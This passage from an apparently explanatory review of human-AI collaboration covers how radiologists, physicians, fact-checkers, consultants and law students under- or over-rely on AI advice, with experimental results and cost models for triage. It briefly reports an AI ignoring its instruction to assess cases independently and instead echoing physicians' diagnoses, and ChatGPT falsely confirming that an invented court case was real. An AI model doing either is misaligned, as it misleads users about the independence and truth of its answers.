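This calculation shows only that the two findings can coexist. None of these experiments measured both how much weight radiologists gave the AI's advice and how the same people responded to planted errors.

The example also predicts that uncertain experts will accept more wrong advice than confident ones, but the evidence is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance on the AI fell slightly with experience and with confidence in the first estimate. Inexperienced readers were also the most affected in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments. But none of these studies assigned confidence or experience at random, and inexperienced readers may have been right to defer more. In Kovach and colleagues' reanalysis of the X-ray data, by contrast, radiologists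 seemed to revise their assessments more when a strong prediction contradicted a confident opinion than when they had been undecided.

The form of the advice may matter too. The radiologists who neglected the AI saw probabilities, while the mammography readers saw a category and Vinas's physicians saw a label. People can adopt a category as their own answer without seeing how close the AI was to a different one, which might encourage them to accept or reject advice outright. This is conjecture, because the experiments also differ in their participants, tasks and error rates, and none of them compared the two formats on the same cases. Labels don't always persuade people either. In Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs of faces, people who saw a short verbal recommendation usually kept their first answer. A hospital could test the idea by showing half of its radiologists "80%"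 and the other half "pneumonia likely" for the same X-rays, with the same AI mistakes in both groups.

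## Finding the cause of the misuse

Radiologists who stay too close to their first opinion may be overrating their own reading or underrating the AI. They may also want to avoid the effort of rethinking a case, or worry about who will be blamed for a mistake. Any of these causes can lead to the same entry in a patient's file, so counting errors isn't enough to identify the right one.

### Overconfidence and distrust can look the same

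Suppose half of all patients have a certain finding. For one patient, a radiologist's own evidence supports a 70% probability of the finding, and a well-calibrated AI with independent errors gives 80%. Combining the two correctly gives 90%. A radiologist who distrusts the AI and gives it half its proper weight gets 82%. An overconfident radiologist, who gives the AI full weight but counts their own evidence twice, gets 96%.

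Now suppose the radiologist's own evidence supports only 30%. Combining it correctly with the AI's advice gives 63%, but the distrustful radiologist gets 46% and the overconfident one 42%. If the cut-off for treatment is 50%, both wrongly go against the AI. They would make the same decision about every patient, because both give the AI's advice and their own evidence weights in the same ratio, and in this example only that ratio determines which side of 50% the answer falls on. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two radiologists by their decisions, but they can by their stated probabilities, which overconfidence makes too extreme and distrust makes too moderate.

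### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) separated the two causes in an online experiment on fact-checking. The participants were members of the public, not professionals, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. The sample resembled the US adult population in sex, age and ethnicity.

Participants read statements based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of them true, and used a slider to give the probability that each was true. They could follow a link to a Google search or use any other source. After each answer, they saw whether the statement was true. They earned 35 cents for every correct classification, and more accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

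The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers calibrated its scores by checking how often statements with each score were true. They explained this to participants and tested their understanding.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged thirty statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. They were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the AI alone (73.3%). When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it, which means they under-responded to the AI when its advice was most informative.

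To find the cause of the misuse, the researchers needed to know how informative people's own evidence was on statements where they could also see the AI's probability. They estimated this from a second stage with 2,000 other people, who saw the AI's probability for some statements and only the overall share of true statements for others. This stage also tested several policies for dividing cases between people and the AI.

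When people answer without seeing the AI's probability, their answers reflect only their own evidence, though they may overstate its strength. If the statements they rate at 95% turn out to be true 80% of the time, their evidence supports a probability of only 80%. The researchers assumed that people who make the same measured effort on similar statements find equally good evidence whether or not they can see the AI's probability. This let them estimate how strong people's own evidence was when the AI's probability was visible.

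The last step was to match evidence to answers by rank. For example, among answers to statements that the AI gave an 80% probability, the tenth highest in every hundred comes from someone whose own evidence also ranked tenth. Repeating this for every rank and AI probability shows how much the final answer changes when only the person's evidence changes and when only the AI's probability changes.

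The researchers compared how strongly people reacted to their own evidence and to the AI's with how strongly a perfect reasoner would react. They defined overconfidence as reacting too strongly to one's own evidence, and "AI neglect" as reacting too weakly to the AI's. AI neglect is narrower than automation neglect, which compares the weights people give to the two sources and so also includes people who only overreact to their own evidence.

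Participants gave far too much weight to their own evidence and slightly too little to the AI's. In a simulation, correcting only their overconfidence raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting only their AI neglect raised it by 0.1. Perfect reasoning would have raised it by 2.2. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky conclude that overconfidence explains almost all of the under-response.

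A simpler check on the stated probabilities supports these findings. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. The simulation depends on stronger assumptions, including that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered it in advance. If the AI's probability led people to look for different evidence without changing how long they searched, this would wrongly appear in the results as a way of weighing evidence.

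### Why the radiologists look different

Agarwal and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about radiologists, who gave roughly the right weight to their own opinions and far too little to the AI's. The table compares the weights in the Grether equation, including the version for radiologists that first corrects their unaided probabilities for miscalibration.

| Group | Weight on the AI (*b*) | Weight on own evidence (*d*) |
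|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, main estimate | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Radiologists, after correcting for miscalibration | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both groups gave the AI less weight than their own evidence, so both showed automation neglect. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate their abilities but are more open to advice.

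Part of the difference could come from how the two teams measured people's own evidence. The main radiology estimate takes a radiologist's unaided probability at face value. Someone who is equally overconfident with and without the AI would appear to give their own opinion exactly the right weight, so a *d* of 0.88 can't rule out overconfidence.

The corrected equation allows a fairer comparison with the fact-checkers. If the radiologists had been overconfident, the correction should have raised *d*, but *d* fell to 0.64. This suggests that professionals don't greatly overrate themselves, although the corrected equation fits the data poorly. The correction also makes their distrust of the AI look much milder.

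The tasks differed too. The fact-checkers found out after every statement whether the AI had been right, which working radiologists seldom do. They could also search for evidence that the AI didn't have, whereas the radiologists were looking at the same image as the AI. The fact-checkers' unaided assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). To test the suggestion about professionals and amateurs properly, researchers would have to give both groups the same task.

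### Who gains from the AI

If overconfidence makes people under-use advice, those who know their own limits should gain more from an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this with 732 people from Prolific in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. The task, which Kovach and colleagues later adapted, was to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. The AI gave the probability that each person was, and participants knew it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

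Caplin and colleagues had each participant judge some photographs without the AI. They used these judgments to measure ability (how often the person was right) and calibration (how close the person's average confidence was to their accuracy). They used other photographs to measure the AI's effect.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had it would have done better by always following it. Most participants (79.5%) were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 points.

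Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more from the AI. The gain was 2.2 points smaller for people whose ability was one standard deviation higher, with calibration held equal. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly ten points. The more confident participants lost out mainly on photographs where the AI was right, and the less confident ones on photographs where it was wrong. Overconfidence should produce this pattern, because it makes people reject good advice.

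Caplin and colleagues could not assign calibration at random, and people who judge themselves well may also be better at judging advice. General intelligence doesn't seem to explain the result, though, because the association hardly changed when the researchers controlled for scores on a reasoning test.

The evidence on professionals is weaker. Yu and colleagues found no consistent predictor among radiologists, but they looked at skill without considering calibration. When Martin considered both, accuracy one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain 0.69 points smaller, and calibration one standard deviation higher with a gain 0.49 points larger. Both differences are large compared with the average gain of 0.52 points.

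When accuracy was considered alone, its association with the gain was roughly half as large and no longer quite significant (p = 0.052). This suggests that the less accurate radiologists, who had more room to improve, also tended to be worse calibrated, which held back their gains.

Martin's finding about calibration is fragile. It lost significance when he compared confidence with accuracy separately in ten bands of confidence, and also in a group of 140 radiologists intended to match the one that Yu and colleagues studied. When he replaced calibration with a measure of overconfidence, more overconfident radiologists gained less, but this could be chance (p = 0.12). Overconfidence may contribute to radiologists' misuse of AI, but these data can't establish it.

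### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

People who distrust an AI may think it is less accurate than it is, or may dislike relying on a machine however accurate. Researchers can detect the mistaken belief by asking how often people think the AI is right. To detect the dislike, they can give two groups identical advice and tell one group it came from a person.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

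Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Laypeople in their experiments gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. The two findings are compatible, because people can start with a high opinion of algorithms and lose it once they see one make mistakes. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms may be a preference for one's own judgement.

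Experts seem more resistant to AI advice than laypeople. According to the literature review in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), professional forecasters showed much less algorithm appreciation than laypeople, which made them less accurate. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

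Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this resistance mainly to people's confidence in their own competence. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that professionals know their abilities and simply distrust outside advice. A hospital could test whether the source of the advice matters by giving its radiologists the same second opinion under two labels, "AI" and "colleague". If they discount both equally, distrust of AI isn't the cause.

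Few radiologists in the X-ray experiment openly distrusted the AI. But someone can think an AI is accurate and still underestimate how far its output should change their mind. Better information about accuracy may not fix this. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, it made little difference, and people revised their judgments in broadly the same way whatever they believed about the AI's accuracy.

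### Two ways of saving effort

An expert can save effort by not examining a case closely, as Dell'Acqua suspected his recruiters of doing. The fact-checkers did somewhat less work when they could see the AI's probability. Their average time per statement fell from about 48 to 45 seconds. They reported using an outside source for 63% of statements, down from 69%, and clicked the search link for 37%, down from 42%.

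People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% probability of being true than when the AI gave it 50%. Some of this difference arose because the statements with more confident AI ratings were also slightly easier for people. Showing the AI's probability saved about seven seconds per statement when it was above 75%, but only about one second when it was between 25% and 75%.

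Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that the lost effort reduced how often people's own evidence pointed to the right answer by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reduction was 2.7 points for statements that the AI gave less than a 25% chance of being true.

It makes sense to check less when the AI is almost certain, as long as people then rely less on their own opinion. The fact-checkers seem not to have done this, since they were especially overconfident when they had used no outside source. Overconfidence and reduced effort can therefore make each other worse.

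Experts can also save effort by ignoring the AI, since comparing its advice with their own view takes work. Wolczynski and colleagues gave people a series of personal finance decisions with AI advice that was always sound. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less of it as the series went on. They never learned whether the AI had been right, so they can't have been reacting to its mistakes. The decline was smaller when the AI gave no advice on some decisions, which is consistent with people tiring of evaluating advice.

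These participants only rated themselves as knowledgeable, but there is related evidence from hospitals. Wolczynski and colleagues describe a field study of three radiology departments. In two of them, radiologists stopped using the AI's output in their final judgements because they found it too demanding to deal with. If professionals accept a smaller share of recommendations as more accumulate, while the AI's accuracy stays the same, that would point to this cause.

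### Fear of blame

A radiologist can combine the evidence perfectly and still make a different decision because of how a court might see that decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research into this legal risk by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who published their main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case didn't mention AI, just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% did. In the other case, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer, and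 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found it.

Suppose an unnecessary follow-up scan does the radiologist 1 unit of harm, losing a lawsuit does 100, and every missed bleed ends in court. If the AI found nothing, a missed bleed does the radiologist 50 units of harm on average, so ordering a scan is worthwhile for the radiologist when the chance of a bleed exceeds 2.0%. If the AI flagged the patient, the average harm rises to about 73 units and the cut-off drops to 1.4%. The flag may also be good evidence of a bleed, which is a separate, medical reason to scan, but the cut-off drops because the radiologist is more likely to lose in court. Bernstein fears that the lower cut-off will lead to more unnecessary scans, which raise costs and make patients anxious.

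Fear of blame encourages doctors to act on an AI's warnings, even false ones, so it is a poor explanation for automation neglect, at least when the AI detects something. It is also unlikely to explain the results of the X-ray experiment, where the radiologists read past cases and had no patients who could sue them.

The jurors may have been punishing apparent carelessness as well as disagreement. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. In the 2025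 experiment, jurors were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate.

Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to give a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

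This evidence doesn't show how real courts behave. The jurors read short, invented cases, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. The jurors also judged only radiologists who had turned out to be wrong. Real juries usually do the same, because patients have no reason to sue a radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm. Doctors may therefore overestimate the legal risk of overruling the AI, since they hear about the lawsuits but not about the many times a colleague was right to overrule it.

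These experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they don't show whether fear of blame changes what doctors do. A hospital could test this with its own radiologists by asking them for a probability of disease as well as a decision. If they order more follow-up scans for patients the AI flagged than for unflagged patients to whom they give the same probability, the AI is changing their decisions without changing their beliefs, and fear of blame is a likely reason.

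## When the AI produces text or analysis instead of a score

When a doctor asks a chatbot about the patient with the cloudy patch, the doctor gets several paragraphs instead of "80%". The answer might include pneumonia as the most likely diagnosis, findings for and against it, cancer as an alternative, and a recommendation for a blood test. The doctor could order the test but reject the diagnosis, or accept the diagnosis without noticing that one of the findings isn't in the patient's notes. No single probability sums up such an answer, so researchers can't estimate one weight *b* for it.

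AI systems that produce text or analysis are usually large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Their users also have to decide what to ask. A doctor who forgets to mention that the patient has no cough may get a worse answer than the model could have given. Poor results can therefore come from asking badly, as well as from ignoring good answers or accepting bad ones. Researchers can rule out bad questions as a cause by showing everyone the same prepared answer, or look for them in saved conversations. Knowing what experts thought before they saw the answer helps researchers tell whether they ignored or accepted it.

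### A chatbot that outscored its users

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

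Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with GPT-4 weren't detectably faster either. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, although it made only three attempts at the six cases.

All the physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, so lack of use wasn't the problem. But the researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts, while the physicians wrote whatever questions they liked. The physicians may have asked poor questions, or they may have dismissed good answers from GPT-4. Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

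Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, largely removed the need to write good prompts. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 other physicians, who pasted the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. One group did this at the start. The other group first answered alone, then pasted in the case and their answers, and the AI compared their assessment with its own. The first group scored 85%. The second group scored 75% before using the AI and 82% after. The AI alone scored about 90%, which was not significantly better than either group's final score.

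This makes poor questions a plausible reason for the earlier result, but the two trials differed in other ways. The later participants had more experience with chatbots, and the customised AI also criticised their reasoning. Part of the second group's improvement could also have come from looking at the case twice.

Everett and colleagues found a different problem with asking. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it often didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from the second group, the list the AI was meant to produce independently contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI hadn't seen the physicians' answers, this happened in 3% of cases.

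When an AI repeats what the doctor has told it, its agreement should raise the doctor's confidence less than if it had reached the same conclusion independently. Doctors can avoid this by asking for the AI's assessment before they mention their own.

Goh's group also ran a trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians chose treatments and next steps. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they didn't outperform GPT-4 alone. Final scores can't show whether any potential benefit was lost because physicians asked GPT-4 poor questions or because they used its answers poorly.

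### Good answers that physicians left out

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, for up to three possible diagnoses per case. Participants included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with it. GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time. Everyone in the AI group saw the same prepared suggestions from GPT-5, so poor questions can't explain why they did worse than GPT-5 alone.

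Most of the measured loss came from ignoring good advice. Participants corrected only 85 of the 178 initially wrong answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was right. Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 seem to include answers for which GPT-5's suggestion was also right, so this doesn't mean that participants rejected nearly all the wrong advice.

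Before getting the AI's help, participants in the AI group answered correctly only 25.4% of the time, less often than the group without AI. They may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming. Comparing their answers before and after the help would put the AI's benefit at 32 percentage points, while comparing the two groups puts it at only 20. The benefit may be even smaller in a hospital, where doctors without AI could look things up.

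*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared what an AI suggested with what physicians then wrote. For the 2026 version, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each handled two cases without AI, two with a chatbot running GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Specialists had rated more than 4,000 possible actions in advance, and an automated grader checked which of these actions each plan included.

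The physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Some never used the chatbot. The physicians exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it in the cases where they used it, and those who sent more messages did no better.

In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested an appropriate step that the physician then left out. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or the answers GPT-5.4 gave them, because the physicians and the AI each included useful things that the other missed.

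Some of the omissions may not have been mistakes. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might not think necessary to write down, and the grader often counted an implied step as missing. The saved conversations show which good suggestions the physicians ignored, but not how much better the answers would have been if the physicians had asked better questions.

Wu and colleagues also tested 20 recent language models and four specialised medical tools on their own, mostly in May and June 2026. Following the systems' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on which one was used, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the AI rates are probably too high for the best current systems.

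More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a vital test that the AI didn't recommend. A missing test is harder for a physician to notice than a dangerous drug on the list, because they have to know already that the test belongs there.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Reasons and sources should help an expert tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could then change their own.

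Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. Physicians corrected 110 of these and left 61 wrong. In another 48, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They ignored good advice more often than they gave in to bad advice, partly because the AI was usually right. They made each error in about 35% of the decisions where it was possible.

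The physicians relied heavily on the passages, even though a passage can be about the right disease without justifying the AI's answer. When the AI was right, they corrected their own mistakes 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported its answer, and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When the AI was wrong, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a passage supported it, but only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

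The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad passages at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged the passages more generously, in which case the passages didn't cause the switch. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without sources. The AI was Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic can run on its own computers. GPT-5, a stronger model, answered about 93% of questions from the same collection correctly.

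Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did assign explanations at random. They gave 101 US radiologists twenty cases with scans, along with either GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or no advice. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with radiologists who had no AI. The last column shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was wrong.

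| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning looks best, but GPT-4's advice was also most accurate in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. This also removed many of the cases in which the format could have mattered, so it doesn't settle whether the reasoning itself helped.

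The ranked list is more worrying because radiologists often gave the same wrong diagnosis that GPT-4 had put first. This may be because a list of alternatives makes it look as if someone has already considered them. However, the matching rates include some radiologists who would have made the same mistake without help.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues trained physicians in Pakistan to use language models before testing them. Among the 58 who completed the trial, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. This gain was far larger than in Goh's trial, but these physicians also scored much lower without AI than Goh's, which left more room for improvement. Because both groups had received the training, the trial measures the effect of GPT-4o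 on trained physicians, not the effect of the training.

GPT-4o alone still scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who used it. The physicians wrote their own questions for GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the scores whether they asked poor questions or ignored good answers.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi's group offered prepared GPT-4o recommendations for six cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the recommendations.

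Physicians scored 84.9% when all the recommendations were sound and 73.3% when three of the six were flawed, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. The researchers prepared the answers themselves and assigned the errors at random, so the bad advice must have caused the drop. Twenty hours of training evidently didn't prevent it, but may have made it smaller; the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

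Also, no group worked without AI, so the 28 points combine the harm from bad advice with the lack of the good advice that the other group received. A physician who recognised and ignored every error could still have scored lower than one who received correct advice.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates deference to bad AI advice from mistakes doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened and produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the AI was wrong, doctors made the same mistake 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. So most of the apparent deference would have happened anyway, and the 17-point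 difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The doctors listed the right diagnosis among their first three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the AI. The doctors without the AI couldn't look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. The AI could use only what came up in the conversation, so if a doctor failed to ask the patient about a symptom, the AI couldn't take it into account either.

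Real clinics may differ from these tests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with the notes of those who hadn't. A classifier could hardly tell them apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot's text. The notes would also look alike if the doctors had barely used the assessment.

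### Consultants inside and outside the model's competence

Dell'Acqua, who ran the experiment with recruiters, also worked on the best-known trial in consulting, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it well. The frontier in the title is the boundary between what a model can and can't do. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides.

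One set of tasks, on developing and marketing a new shoe, was within GPT-4's competence. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better.

The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet alone was misleading, but the interviews contained the details needed to correct it. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer. With GPT-4, 70% did, and with both GPT-4 and the introduction, 60% did.

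Most consultants could evidently solve this problem themselves, so they most likely did worse with GPT-4 because they accepted its bad output. But the trial didn't record what each consultant thought about the case before using GPT-4, and better questions might have produced a right answer. The introduction was supposed to improve their questions, but the group that received it did worst, perhaps because it also made them trust GPT-4 more.

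The trial is now useful mainly as evidence about people. A current model might solve the brand problem easily and fail at something else, and a consultant would still have no obvious way to tell which tasks to do without AI.

### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and relied on its answer that the case was. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. This is a clear case of accepting bad output, because a search in a legal database would have shown within minutes that the decisions didn't exist. Court cases can't show how common this mistake is, because nobody counts the lawyers who checked a citation, found it was invented and removed it.

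*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with advanced law students instead of practising lawyers. The students completed six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

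Students who used o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those who used Vincent AI handed in about as little as those with no AI. When a tool's invention reaches the final work, the student has accepted bad output. The trial can therefore reveal that error, but not how much good output students ignored, because nobody graded the tools' output separately.

Professionals still need to check an AI tool's answers when it retrieves real sources. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that do this and found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers. Those tools are now old, but the type of error matters because it takes time to detect. A lawyer can find out in a minute whether a decision exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

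### The cost of checking

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to write a memo. Asking the AI for a draft takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 25. If the draft is unusable, the lawyer writes the memo from scratch. Using the AI then saves time on average only if more than half of its drafts are usable. If checking takes 45 minutes, more than 83% have to be usable.

The lawyer could save much more time by not checking, which becomes more tempting as the AI improves. If one draft in five contains a serious error, the lawyer finds one for roughly every two hours of checking, but this rises to more than eight hours if only one in twenty does. Skipping the check may then look reasonable even when a single error could lose the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

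Experts can also lose the time savings by checking everything. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. In real clinics, doctors seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they used. The drafts were usually longer than the doctors' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt their workload had fallen.

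Estimates of what AI can do often leave out the time people spend explaining the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of their work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as at least as good as a human expert's in just under half of the tasks, about three times the share for models from the year before. Models have improved further since. But the popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply counts only the time and cost of running the model.

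## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the expert or both

An expert's time is worth paying for only when the expert improves the decision. If an AI gives a probability for each patient, a hospital can use that probability to decide whether the case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI.

Computer scientists have studied similar choices since the 1990s. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) distinguishes selective prediction, in which an AI abstains when its confidence is low, from algorithmic triage, which assigns those cases to a person. In radiology, Agarwal and colleagues also consider the cost of the radiologist's time and the option of showing the radiologist the AI's output.

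### Weighing mistakes against time

For each AI output, Agarwal and colleagues choose the option with the lowest total cost:

total cost = *m* × expected decision loss + cost of the expert's time

Here *m* is the dollar cost of missing a disease. The decision loss measures mistakes in units of missed diseases, so an unnecessary treatment half as bad as a miss counts as 0.5. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient, with or without AI, and the AI's output is free.

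Suppose missing a disease costs $1,000 and treating a healthy patient costs $500. The AI estimates a 1% chance of disease for one patient and a 40% chance for another. Dismissing the first patient without a radiologist has an expected cost of $10. For the second, the expected cost is $400 for dismissal and 0.60 × $500 = $300 for treatment, so the AI's best decision is to treat. The table compares the $10 and $300 costs with invented figures for radiologists.

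| AI's probability | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $12 + $10 = $22 | $11 + $10 = $21 |
| 40% | $300 | $200 + $10 = $210 | $230 + $10 = $240 |

The AI should decide the first case, and a radiologist who can't see the AI's output should decide the second. If a miss cost only $50, the AI should decide both. Its mistakes on the second case would cost $15 on average, compared with $10 for the radiologist's mistakes plus $10 for the radiologist's time.

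### Who should see the AI's output

A Bayesian expert, who combines all the evidence correctly, should see the AI's output on every case they decide, because extra evidence can't make their decisions worse on average. With such experts, a hospital only has to choose between automation and assistance, and would automate only to save time.

An expert who ignores the overlap between their own evidence and the AI's can do worse with the AI than without it, so the hospital may do better to hide the output. Amin and colleagues show how the best arrangement changes as the AI improves. In the earlier example from their model, prior knowledge had a precision of 1 and the expert's own evidence a precision of 2. If the AI's evidence has precision *a* and the overlap is λ, the expected losses are:

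expert alone = 1/3

AI alone = 1/(1 + *a*)

expert with AI, ignoring overlap = 1/(3 + *a*) + 2*a*λ/(3 + *a*)²

The table shows which values of *a* make each arrangement best, leaving aside the cost of time.

| Overlap (λ) | Expert alone | Expert with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | below 3 | above 3 |
| 0.7 | below 1.2 | 1.2 to 2.3 | above 2.3 |
| 0.9 | below 2 | never | above 2 |

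When the overlap is high, the hospital should switch directly from the expert alone to the AI alone. A good enough AI beats the assisted expert in every row, but only because the expert misuses its output. A perfect reasoner with the same output would never do worse than the AI alone, so experts who learned to use it better would remain useful for longer.

### The best division of X-rays

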